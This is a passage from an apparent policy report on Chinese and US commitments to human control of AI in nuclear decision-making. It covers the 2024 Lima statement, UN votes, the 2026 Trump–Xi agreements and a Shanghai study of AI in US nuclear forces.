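A larger gap concerns decision support. The Chinese texts apply human control to weapons, whereas the 2022 US commitment also covers the information behind a nuclear decision. If a Chinese warning program mistook a satellite launch for an attack and its report reached the leadership without an officer's review, the formula about weapon systems would not be violated, because no weapon would have acted on its own. The 2023 Initiative comes closest to filling the gap, stating that AI should always remain "under human control". However, that line appears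 in a passage about making AI explainable and traceable, and it is addressed to research and development organizations rather than the military.

### "Absolute military advantage" as criticism of Washington

The foreign ministry did not say which countries it meant when it warned against seeking absolute military advantage. Taken literally, the warning also covers China, which is a major country. Reading it as criticism of the United States is an interpretation, but there are good grounds for it.

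One is that such a warning matters most to whoever is nearest to having the advantage, which by Cotton's own account was the United States. Stronger evidence comes from the white paper, which says that "a certain country seeks absolute strategic superiority" and accuses it of pursuing "absolute security", leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and building Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump announced in 2025. Only the United States fits that description. The Chinese noun in the April submission, 优势, can mean either "advantage" or "superiority", so the two phrases may be even closer in Chinese than in English.

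In *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*, the Federation of American Scientists found an earlier example of the same habit. China's 2019 defence white paper complained of setbacks to arms control and an "unexpected turn" on Iran without saying who was responsible.

Because the Chinese phrase does not name the United States, other governments can support it at the UN as a general principle more easily than they could support an attack on Washington, and China can deny that it singled anyone out. But the word "absolute" greatly narrows what the principle rules out, since a country can seek a large lead in AI and still say that it does not want an absolute one. Cotton's hope to widen the American lead goes against the spirit of the phrase but perhaps not its wording, and China can use the same loophole.

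In these documents, the Chinese government holds Washington responsible for nuclear danger in general, but it does not hold anyone in particular responsible for the part that comes from AI. The documents therefore do not directly support the claim that the United States is the main source of AI-related nuclear risk. The white paper blames "this certain country" for a rising danger of nuclear conflict because it keeps adjusting its nuclear policies, holds on to a massive stockpile and strengthens its ability to fight a nuclear war. Two sentences later, the white paper lists AI with space and cyberspace as a field in which military uses are "developing at a fast pace", but it does not specify whose uses. The government probably expected readers to connect the two ideas, though the white paper does not connect them explicitly.

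### American missile defence and Chinese early warning

The white paper devotes far more attention to missile defence than to AI in command systems. China accuses the unnamed country of advancing Golden Dome "without restraint", seeking to put weapons in space and deliberately "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense". Missile defence can support an attack because a system too weak to stop a full salvo might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. A country with a smaller arsenal can therefore see it as part of a plan to strike first. The complaint is also relevant to NC3 modernization, because satellites that track missiles for warning can also help to guide interceptors. The white paper does not draw that connection, and it makes no specific complaint about American nuclear command and control.

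The paper names the United States elsewhere, when it compares Chinese and American military spending and when it criticises the plan for Washington and London to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. The coy phrase "certain country" is therefore a choice made for particular passages.

The white paper briefly discusses China's own forces, stating that China is improving its "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", as well as the survivability of its weapons. The government thus confirms the general aim of the early-warning work that outside analysts had already reported. The white paper also describes nuclear command as "highly centralized under a streamlined and efficient process", with units following the orders of the Central Military Commission exactly. It adds that laws and "reliable technical means" prevent accidental or unauthorized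 launches.

China does not say in the document whether AI plays any part in this. The question matters because better warning and a faster response would make it technically possible to launch before incoming missiles land. China promises in the same document to strike "only after being attacked", but does not say whether a confirmed warning would count as an attack. If it would, an error in Chinese warning software would be as dangerous as one in American software. The capabilities China lists for itself are also much the same as those the United States is buying.

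The white paper proposes to reduce nuclear risk mainly through policy commitments rather than technology. It says that nuclear states should give up policies of first use, and that the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty should promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. China objects to the "hypocritical approach" of provoking crises and then calling for measures to reduce nuclear risk. It also thinks that no such measure can apply to every country, because arsenals and policies differ so much. This view may partly explain China's reserve when other governments wrote rules on AI and nuclear weapons.

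### The summits on responsible military AI

Some of those rules came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held outside the UN in The Hague in 2023 and in Seoul in September 2024. In Seoul, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a non-binding Blueprint for Action, which included a pledge to keep "human control and involvement" in actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that China attended but did not sign. The organizers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine.

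Accounts differ on whether China joined the 2023 summit's Call to Action, though its 2024 refusal is certain. Saalman counts China among the countries that did not join in 2023, whereas press reports at the time listed it as a signatory. Saalman adds that China has also shunned the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023.

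China did not sign the Seoul Blueprint but accepted the principle of human control in the Lima statement two months later, so it is very unlikely that the principle itself kept China from signing. The Blueprint's pledge covered "all actions" of a certain kind, in language close to what Washington, London and Paris use about themselves, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons. China may have objected to the wider wording or to signing a text that Western governments had shaped, but the public record does not show which.

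### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In 2025 Mexico took the subject of AI in nuclear command systems to the UN General Assembly. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes this as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with it. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out machines initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons. It also raised concerns about distorted information and shorter response times. The preamble noted and quoted what China and the United States had affirmed in Lima.

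The Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution on December 1, 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained, as did India and Pakistan, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

France explained the three Western votes against the resolution in a joint statement after the committee vote on October 31. In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France objected that the text did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated all three countries' commitment to human control of every action "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The Trump administration thus endorsed the substance of the 2022 US commitment while opposing the resolution, so its opposition did not imply support for automated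 launch.

Russia had different reasons. The day before the vote, its delegate argued against separating nuclear AI from the wider question of strategic stability, and said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The delegate added that countries had not yet agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so they could interpret any promise differently. These remarks come from an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The point about definitions is fair and applies equally to the Lima statement and to China's "relevant weapon systems".

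China's reasons are the least clear. RSIS reports that its reasoning was "similar to that of the other" nuclear states, but those states gave two quite different explanations. On October 30, the Chinese delegate spoke only about a Japanese resolution on disarmament, opposing it partly because it would turn transparency into a uniform standard. China wanted each country to decide what to disclose according to its own circumstances. The same concern may explain its abstention on AI, since Mexico's resolution invited nuclear states to report how they put human control into practice. However, the invitation was voluntary, which weakens this explanation. Abstaining does not necessarily signal hostility. Japan also abstained, and told the committee that it valued Mexico's work but wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities.

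In the speeches, the Western powers also leave out names. The Chinese delegate accused "a certain nuclear superpower" of evading its duty to disarm, and the Western states complained in their joint statement of an "opaque build-up" by "one nuclear-weapon State". Three days after that statement, the US delegate named China, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War and "cannot claim to be working to prevent an arms race with this behavior".

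A second resolution that autumn dealt with military AI in general and called for three days of talks among member states in 2026. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5. China did not vote against it. Klare lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but now saw a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralized control of a critical technology.

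### General words and universal rules

The strongest objection to the Chinese documents is that their wording lets China criticise others while committing itself to very little. This objection appeared within two weeks of the first document, when The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the position paper "gibberish". That was unfair, because the paper contains several clear principles, but the complaint in the headline was correct and applies to more than autonomous weapons. China decides which weapon systems are "relevant", what counts as "absolute" and which defence capabilities are "legitimate". A critic can apply these words to almost any American programme, but it is hard to name a Chinese one that the documents would oblige China to stop or change.

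None of the four Chinese texts is as specific about nuclear decisions as the US commitment of 2022. Defenders of the documents can reasonably answer that governments usually begin with general principles and negotiate the details later. American wording also includes vague terms, such as "critical" actions and "appropriate levels" of human judgment. General promises can also be held against the country that makes them, as the US delegate did with China's opposition to arms races.

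China's case for making rules through the UN is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. The white paper argues that codes written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace norms that everyone accepts, and should not become an excuse for sanctions. All four texts call for wide participation in making rules, and the 2023 Initiative asks for a larger voice for developing countries. The Seoul summit's sponsors left out Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, and this limits what a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons can achieve. Saalman records that China has also told the conventional weapons talks that deciding which autonomous weapons are acceptable requires a legal instrument. Such an instrument would be firmer than anything the summits produced.

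China wants rules made through the UN to rest on "broad consensus", which in practice gives every large military power a good chance of blocking them. A government can support such a process sincerely or because it expects the process to produce nothing soon, and China's conduct fits either motive. The UN did produce a text on nuclear command that quoted Xi's own commitment. It had the support of 118 countries, but China abstained.

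China could meet much of the objection by publishing a policy that explains how people control the systems that support nuclear decisions, as the Assembly urged. It could have done so in the white paper it released four days before the Assembly voted. That document confirms that China is improving its early warning and nuclear command systems, but does not specify what people must control within them.

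## The US–China commitment to human control over nuclear use, 2024 to 2026

China's most explicit promise of human control over nuclear use is a single sentence that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They met 19 days after General Cotton's speech in Omaha. The United States had asked China for such a promise that May, and American officials said China had refused. The sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps before it, so it does not restrict the decision-support software that Cotton wanted.

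### The American request of May 2024

In an online briefing for journalists in Asia on May 2, 2024, Paul Dean, a senior official in the State Department's arms control bureau, urged China and Russia to declare that only humans, not AI, control nuclear weapons. Torode (2024), in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, reported the appeal for Reuters and noted that China's defence ministry had no immediate comment.

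Dean's own words were milder. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), a reporter asked whether the speed of cyberattacks might change what Washington sought from China on human decision-making. Dean was not sure that the question concerned nuclear weapons, but he restated the American promise, also made by Britain and France, that only a human being would decide on nuclear use. He said that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", and that such a statement would be valuable among the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

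Earlier in the briefing, a Japanese reporter had asked directly about limits on AI in nuclear command. Dean answered by recommending the US-led political declaration on military AI, which by his count 54 countries had joined, and noted that China had not joined. A Chinese official following the briefing could easily have seen the nuclear pledge as another text that Washington had written and wanted others to sign.

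Dean also asked China for less than the United States had promised in 2022, since he mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that inform and execute it. The Lima sentence has the same narrow scope, so there is no need to assume that Chinese negotiators narrowed it.

### The talks in Geneva

Twelve days later, on May 14, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its public account. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said that the American side had discussed AI safety and raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, translated by the policy blog Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry called for the UN to lead on AI rules and objected sternly to American technology restrictions.

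The US delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent diplomats, technology and industry officials, economic planners, internet regulators and staff from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list of participants includes anyone from a defence ministry or the armed forces. These delegations could have discussed a principle about nuclear weapons, but they were poorly equipped to discuss how a command system works.

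A week after the meeting, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) said it was never meant to produce substantive results, and suggested human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds. The author evidently did not know that the subject might already have come up. In June, Tarun Chhabra, who had co-led the American delegation, said that China had rejected the US position on autonomous systems and launch decisions, and The Washington Times wrote that it did so in Geneva.

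### What each government published after Lima

No signed joint document from the Lima meeting has come to light. The White House published one account, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two. The first, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is time-stamped 8:28 a.m. on November 17. A ministry spokesperson gave a fuller account at 12:04 p.m. that day, in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The table compares what each text lists as common ground between the two presidents.

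| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout, 8:28 | Chinese spokesperson, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons | They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same wording, but "stressed" instead of "affirmed" | Same wording as the US readout |
| Risks of AI in general | Address the risks and improve safety | Absent | Deal with the risks and make AI safer |
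| Military AI | Weigh the risks and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Absent | Weigh the risks and adopt a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
| Nuclear warning, analysis and suggested options | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The spokesperson's version shows that Beijing accepted the sentence on military AI as well as the one on nuclear weapons. The earlier Chinese text, from 8:28, left out the military AI sentence, probably just to be shorter, since the foreign ministry had no obvious reason to hide a sentence about prudence. "Prudent and responsible" was China's own phrase, from its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The two sides may have traded wording, with Washington getting the line on nuclear weapons and Beijing the line on military AI, although no negotiator has confirmed this.

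The Chinese-language readout, *习近平同美国总统拜登在利马举行会晤*, which a newspaper in Guangdong province printed on November 18, is slightly less clear than the English. Its clause 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定 can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should stick to a decision to have humans control the weapons' use. The foreign ministry's English translation uses the first meaning, as the American version does. Humans remain in control under either reading.

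None of these versions of the nuclear sentence mentions AI, and the connection to AI comes from the sentences around it. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) made the link explicit, reporting an agreement that people and not AI "should make decisions" on nuclear use. That fairly describes the intention, but making a decision requires more of a person than having control over it. A leader who approves the one option a program has recommended arguably has control over the decision, even though the program did much of the deciding.

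### What the sentence covers

The commitment applies to the decision whether to use nuclear weapons. A country that let a machine make that decision would break it. The commitment does not specify which person must decide, what that person must know or how much time they must have. It also does not cover the sensors that detect an attack, the analysis of whether the attack is real, the list of responses presented to a leader, or the transmission of the order afterwards.

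The Lima sentence does not require a human to assess warnings of an attack. In September 1983, Soviet sensors mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real attack would be far larger and did not recommend retaliation. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* uses the episode to support the Lima agreement, arguing that a machine trained on the doctrine of the time might have assessed the warning differently. But Petrov's job was only to assess the warning, and he had no authority to launch anything. A government could replace him with a program that reports straight to its leader and still comply with the agreement, as long as the leader made the decision.

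The same essay describes a NATO exercise two months later, when Soviet forces responded to dummy warheads on Western aircraft by readying real ones. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, advised his superiors not to respond in kind. A program that suggests options would have the same advisory role. In both cases, the person whose judgment changed the outcome worked at a stage that the two presidents' commitment does not cover.

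The Brookings essay also proposes that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should extend to conventional attacks on nuclear weapons. It bases this on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when nearly all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which could have led to nuclear war. The Lima sentence does not cover such attacks. This omission is serious for China because Chinese strategists worry about losing their missiles to conventional strikes as well as nuclear ones.

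Cotton's proposals were compatible with the Lima text, since his software would help prepare options and a person would still decide. The US commitment of 2022 is stricter than the Lima sentence because it also requires human involvement in "informing" a decision, which includes work such as Petrov's assessment of a missile warning. Lima therefore added nothing to what the United States had already promised about its own forces, but China accepted part of that commitment for the first time.

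Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made modest claims for the agreement when he briefed reporters in Lima. He said that the two countries had never made this statement before and called it a basic principle on which to build (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). Asked about the threat, he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried instead about two nuclear powers with advanced AI failing to agree on "basically anything" in the field. He would not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

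### Why China held back before Lima

American officials have described a Chinese refusal. Chhabra's statement deserves weight because he attended the Geneva meeting, and it fits a wider pattern. In June 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that, according to US officials, China had given no "substantive response" to three American proposals for reducing strategic risks and had declined to schedule a follow-up to the November 2023 arms control talks. That September, China did not sign the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit on military AI.

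This is good evidence that China declined to make the pledge when the United States asked, but much weaker evidence that it wanted to keep open the option of automated launch. Chhabra represented one side of the talks, neither government's readout records an exchange on the subject, and China's reply has never become public. If China had rejected the principle of human control in May, accepting it in November would have meant reversing its nuclear policy within six months. No reversal would have been needed if it had only objected to making the promise on American terms.

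A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether and how Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. Sullivan declined to speak for the Chinese. When pressed, he said that there had been no such agreement when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023 but that there was one now, and he left the reporter "to fill in the gaps". He did not repeat the charge that China had refused, though he had good reason to be tactful that evening.

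Chinese officials have not publicly explained the delay. Their statements from the same period suggest two reasons, and the dates support one better than the other.

One possible reason for China's reluctance is that it wanted a no-first-use treaty. Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reports that China called on the largest nuclear powers to negotiate one in February 2024. This was before Dean's request, so Beijing did not invent the idea to evade him. Chinese officials may well have thought that the United States was asking for a minor promise while refusing the one that mattered. But China accepted human control in Lima even though the United States did not pledge no first use there, so such a pledge cannot have been a firm condition.

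A country with a no-first-use policy still needs human control over its nuclear weapons, because a false alarm like the one Petrov faced could lead it to fire first while believing that it was retaliating.

China's distrust of American-led rules better explains the dates. In Geneva, China wanted the UN to take the lead and complained about US restrictions. It did not join the political declaration that Dean promoted. The Seoul text had broader wording, and AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes it as covering "all actions" concerning the weapons' use. In Lima, Xi could affirm a principle as the American president's equal, in a sentence his own officials had helped negotiate. He did not have to join a list of countries that had already signed.

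In December 2025 China abstained on the General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mexico had proposed the resolution and the United States opposed it, so dislike of American leadership cannot explain the abstention. China may also have been unwilling to accept oversight of whole command systems, whoever proposed it. The Seoul text and the UN resolution both covered more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covered only that decision.

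Unofficial talks may have helped persuade Beijing. Brookings credits five years of talks between American and Chinese specialists, convened with Tsinghua University, with laying the groundwork for the Lima commitment. The Tsinghua centre involved counts 14 rounds since October 2019. Brookings is assessing its own project, and Sullivan did not mention the talks in his briefing. Still, they would have given Chinese experts time to study the idea without American officials publicly asking them to adopt it.

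### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

The government talks that began in Geneva did not become a regular series. After meeting in Busan, South Korea, in 2025, Trump and Xi said they would cooperate on AI, but they did not agree to hold official talks on it again until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes this as a resumption. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the centre, calls the Lima consensus an important "red line" for military AI and suggests ways to extend it.

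Xi went to the White House on September 24. According to the Chinese readout quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that their governments could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI, and that "AI must be kept under human control." The statement was broader than the one in Lima because it covered all AI, but it was also much less specific. The passages on AI that Stan quotes do not mention nuclear weapons.

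Hours before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) accordingly presented the summit as a contrast between Xi's call for safeguards and Trump's resistance to curbs. This contrast can be overstated, since Trump also supported dialogue and cooperation on AI according to the Chinese readout, although the White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

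At the summit, the two leaders did agree on a practical step, a line of communication for incidents involving AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could be useful if, for example, faulty software made one country's forces act in a way that alarmed the other. Public descriptions so far do not show whether it covers nuclear warning systems or whether military officers would take part.

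Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI, which he called one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of the agreement from his remarks. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

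The version covering "any" military decision would include a drone's choice of target, which goes further than the Pentagon's own rule for conventional weapons, while the version covering "major" operations would exclude most such choices. Taken literally, the "any" version even has the machine making the decision. Where Bessent mentioned humans, he said only that they should be "involved", which is weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi affirmed. He was speaking on television about a subject outside his department, so it would be a mistake to read much into single words, but his remarks are the only detailed description of the agreement.

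Voice of America reported in November that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account as saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China had used nearly the same words in a passage for developers in its 2023 Initiative. The wording is compatible with what Bessent described but does not confirm it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

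One version of Cotton's Omaha speech could raise the suspicion that the United States would keep humans in the loop only while this helped it compete. Bessent addressed this suspicion by saying that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, and earlier that week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Like Cotton, he saw no conflict between promising to keep humans in the loop and competing for the best technology.

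Trump and Xi have not jointly repeated the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons in any known text. The Trump administration has not disowned it, and in October 2025 the United States joined Britain and France in restating the wider commitment on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The effect on Chinese criticism

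The Lima statement weakened American criticism of China more than it weakened Chinese criticism of the United States. GZERO Media headlined its September 2024 report on Seoul "China's nuclear noncommitment" and its article on Lima two months later "China says no to AI-powered nukes". After Lima, US officials could no longer say that China rejected human control over the use of nuclear weapons, though they could still ask how China applied it.

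Chinese criticism of American nuclear forces hardly changed after the Lima commitment, because it had never depended on the idea that Washington would let a machine launch missiles. In December 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian raised complaints that the commitment did not address. He dismissed American claims about China's arsenal as hype meant to justify faster US nuclear modernization, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). He said that this undermined global strategic stability, and that the United States, as the largest nuclear power, should make deep cuts first.

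In principle, the commitment also gave Beijing a standard to hold the United States to. Xi told Biden at the same meeting that a country which says one thing and does another damages its own image. But a Chinese official could accuse Washington of breaking the nuclear sentence only if the United States removed people from the decision to use nuclear weapons, and there is no sign that it plans to. The sentence on military AI would be easier to use, since almost any rushed American programme could be called imprudent, but it would be just as easy to use against China. No known official Chinese text cites either sentence against a particular American system, and the white paper of November 2025 used broader wording about "all relevant weapons systems".

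The Chinese scholars who do cite Lima mostly treat it as a basis for cooperation. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University calls it an important political foundation for managing the risks of military AI. He also recognizes its limits, writing that the difficult problem is AI embedded at many points in a large system of people and machines, which goes well beyond who holds the button. Nothing Biden and Xi agreed in Lima rules out American software that tracks missiles or ranks strike options, so a Chinese analyst who objects to such software has to argue from what it could do to China's ability to retaliate.

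## A 2025 Shanghai study of AI in US nuclear forces

In the spring of 2025, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao published the fullest known Chinese study of AI in US nuclear forces. They argue that AI is spreading from American conventional weapons into nuclear ones, that this makes nuclear war between the United States and China more likely, and that Washington's promise to keep a human in the loop will not prevent it. Their reasoning is better than their evidence, because none of the six American examples they mainly rely on shows AI being used inside nuclear command.

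Ding is an assistant researcher at the Shanghai Institute for Global Security and Governance, part of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law. Jiang is an associate professor at Fudan University's development institute. Their article, published in the Chinese-language journal *Global Review* (2025, no. 2), is an interim result of a project on AI in American nuclear weapons. Shanghai's city programme for philosophy and social science funded the project (grant 2023EGJ001).

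City funding does not make the article a statement of Chinese policy. Ding and Jiang studied only the United States and did not compare American uses of AI with Chinese or Russian ones, so they could find a danger there but could not show that it is the largest.

### Sorting American AI by the steps of a decision

Ding and Jiang work within the classical theory of nuclear deterrence associated with the American strategist Thomas Schelling. They ask how AI changes the incentives to strike first or to build more weapons. They leave out trade, diplomacy and political trust, which other scholars of US–China stability include.

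The study groups its American examples by the stages of the "OODA loop", a military model in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. The examples of observing, which covers intelligence and surveillance, include Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse large amounts of video automatically, and a University of Missouri team that trained software to find suspected Chinese air-defence sites in satellite images. The study treats orienting and deciding together, and includes under them the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and units of all its services. Acting covers drones, robotic vessels and other autonomous weapons.

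They then apply the same steps to nuclear forces. At the observing step, they say AI could pick out missile silos and track mobile launchers. At the deciding step they discuss NC3, and at the acting step they discuss warheads, bombers and fighters. They conclude that AI is spreading from conventional weapons into every part of American nuclear operations, even though people in Congress and the government have called for a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons.

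The loop is a convenient way to sort systems, but it shows where AI might be useful, not whether anyone has installed it. An upgrade to a command computer goes under "decide" whether or not it contains AI, and then looks like part of a trend towards AI. The study also counts aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons as nuclear systems. By that standard, better software in an F-35 fighter is a step towards nuclear AI, even if the Air Force wants it for conventional missions.

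### From better sensors to a first strike

One way AI could lead to war, according to the article, is by changing the balance between attack and defence. Ding and Jiang expect AI to improve the guidance, endurance and decision speed of American nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them. They also expect it to help US forces find and destroy Chinese missile bases and submarines, leaving fewer to retaliate. The US Missile Defense Agency is also applying machine learning to tracking and identifying missiles, which could help it stop some of the missiles China has left. If US forces could destroy more of China's weapons at the start and intercept more of the rest, an American president would have a stronger reason to strike first in a crisis.

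This is the soundest part of the article, but conventional surveillance alone would support it, without the claim that AI has spread to nuclear forces. Software that finds a launcher in a satellite image threatens China's deterrent whether STRATCOM or an ordinary intelligence unit uses it.

The study does not estimate how many launchers the United States can find today, how many more it would find with AI, or how many missiles China needs to keep for a second strike. These numbers are important because a modest improvement in tracking would matter a great deal if China were close to losing its second-strike capability, but very little if most of its missiles would still survive.

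The study also covers only the American temptation to strike first. In 2021 the physicist James Acton told the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, that if China or Russia expected an attack on its nuclear forces, it would have reasons to use nuclear weapons first, or to threaten to. Acton was discussing a more effective warhead, but better sensors could create the same pressure. Including this pressure would have strengthened the case that American AI is dangerous. But the study takes China's no-first-use policy as given, and including the pressure would also have raised the awkward possibility that China might abandon that policy in a crisis.

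American research supports part of their concern. Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that nuclear states are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are less confident that they can retaliate. If that is right, American sensors that threaten China's missiles could lead China to adopt the same risky automation that the two Shanghai scholars fear in the United States.

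### Why they distrust the human in the loop

Ding and Jiang acknowledge the US commitment to keep a human in the loop, citing the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and do not accuse Washington of planning to let machines launch missiles. They object that the person making the final decision will unavoidably depend on a machine's judgment, so Washington could keep its commitment to the letter without achieving its purpose.

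The study's footnote describes the promise too narrowly, as a rule that a human must confirm any decision to launch or use nuclear weapons. This leaves out "informing", the part most relevant to the study's complaint. The argument still holds when that part is included, since an officer who checks a warning can defer to software just as easily as a president can.

The authors expect people to defer to AI partly because of time pressure. A nuclear crisis would give commanders only minutes to absorb a huge amount of information under extreme stress. Software could process it quickly and without panic, so commanders might hand over part of the decision. As evidence, the authors cite an American team that cut decision time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds.

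However, faster software can sometimes give people more time. On a battlefield, an army that can fire within seconds forces its opponent to hurry. During a missile attack, the missiles' flight time sets the deadline, so quicker analysis leaves people more time to think. Leaders and staff may not use that time to think, but the cause would then be their behavior rather than a shortage of time.

Misplaced trust is the better of their two reasons. They draw on a 2015 book chapter by Patricia Hardré about why people trust technology too much. People come to think there is no alternative to a digital system, accept its results without regular checks, underestimate its hidden faults, and assume that the safety checks from an old system have carried over to the new one. That last mistake would be particularly easy to make in NC3, where the United States is replacing old equipment piece by piece.

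The study's military example is Lavender, an Israeli program that helped select targets in Gaza. The study cites a 2024 report by *+972 Magazine* in which operators said they added almost nothing beyond approval and treated the program's output as if it were a human decision. The case is good evidence that a required approval can become a formality. But those operators approved targets repeatedly, while a serious nuclear warning is rare and comes to officers who know about past false alarms. Those officers may be more suspicious of the machine, although they will also have had less practice at catching its errors. Horowitz suggests that over-reliance may decline as people gain experience with AI, but nuclear crews could get most of that experience only from exercises.

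The authors give several reasons why an AI system's advice might be wrong. There is little data on which to train software for nuclear decisions. Some installations serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a program might mistake a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. An enemy could also feed the program false radar signals.

Ding and Jiang overstate two risks. They say that deception could lead an AI system to carry out an unnecessary nuclear attack, but software that only gives advice cannot carry out an attack. They also predict that American developers will build hostility towards China into their systems, which would make those systems more likely to recommend aggression, but they give no example of such a system. Chinese developers could build in a similar bias if they started from Ding and Jiang's premise that the United States is using AI to pursue hegemony.

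### How AI could feed an arms race

The second half of the theory concerns arms-race stability. Ding and Jiang say that when American AI threatens China's ability to retaliate, China has to respond. They mention the DF-41, an intercontinental missile with several warheads, the DF-17, a hypersonic missile, and efforts to hide China's retaliatory forces. They also list work on submarine detection, drones, electronic warfare and lasers.

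They say openly that China is developing this last group of capabilities to weaken its opponent's nuclear-related surveillance, command and communications, and ability to carry out a nuclear strike. American officials cite this threat as a reason for rebuilding NC3. The article presents these capabilities only as a Chinese response to American conduct and does not discuss how Washington might respond in turn.

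The missiles' dates do not fit a reaction to AI very well. The study cites a 2017 report for the DF-41 and a report on China's 2019 military parade for the DF-17, so both missiles predate the 2021 American experiments it emphasizes. The headline it cites for the DF-17 also calls it a conventional missile. A long-standing fear of American attack could explain these weapons, with AI adding to that fear only later.

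The United States is also reacting to China. In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, General Gebara (2026) told Congress in April 2026 that China had more than 600 deliverable nuclear warheads and was still adding to them, and that the current American modernization "may not be sufficient". This supports the Shanghai study's picture of a spiral, but not its choice to treat Washington as the starting point.

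They are also concerned about the commercial development of AI. Governments controlled the early development of nuclear weapons, but much of today's AI comes from private companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI. With more parties involved, governments would find it harder to agree on limits and check that everyone obeyed them. Companies also have a financial interest in selling widely, which lowers costs and spreads the technology.

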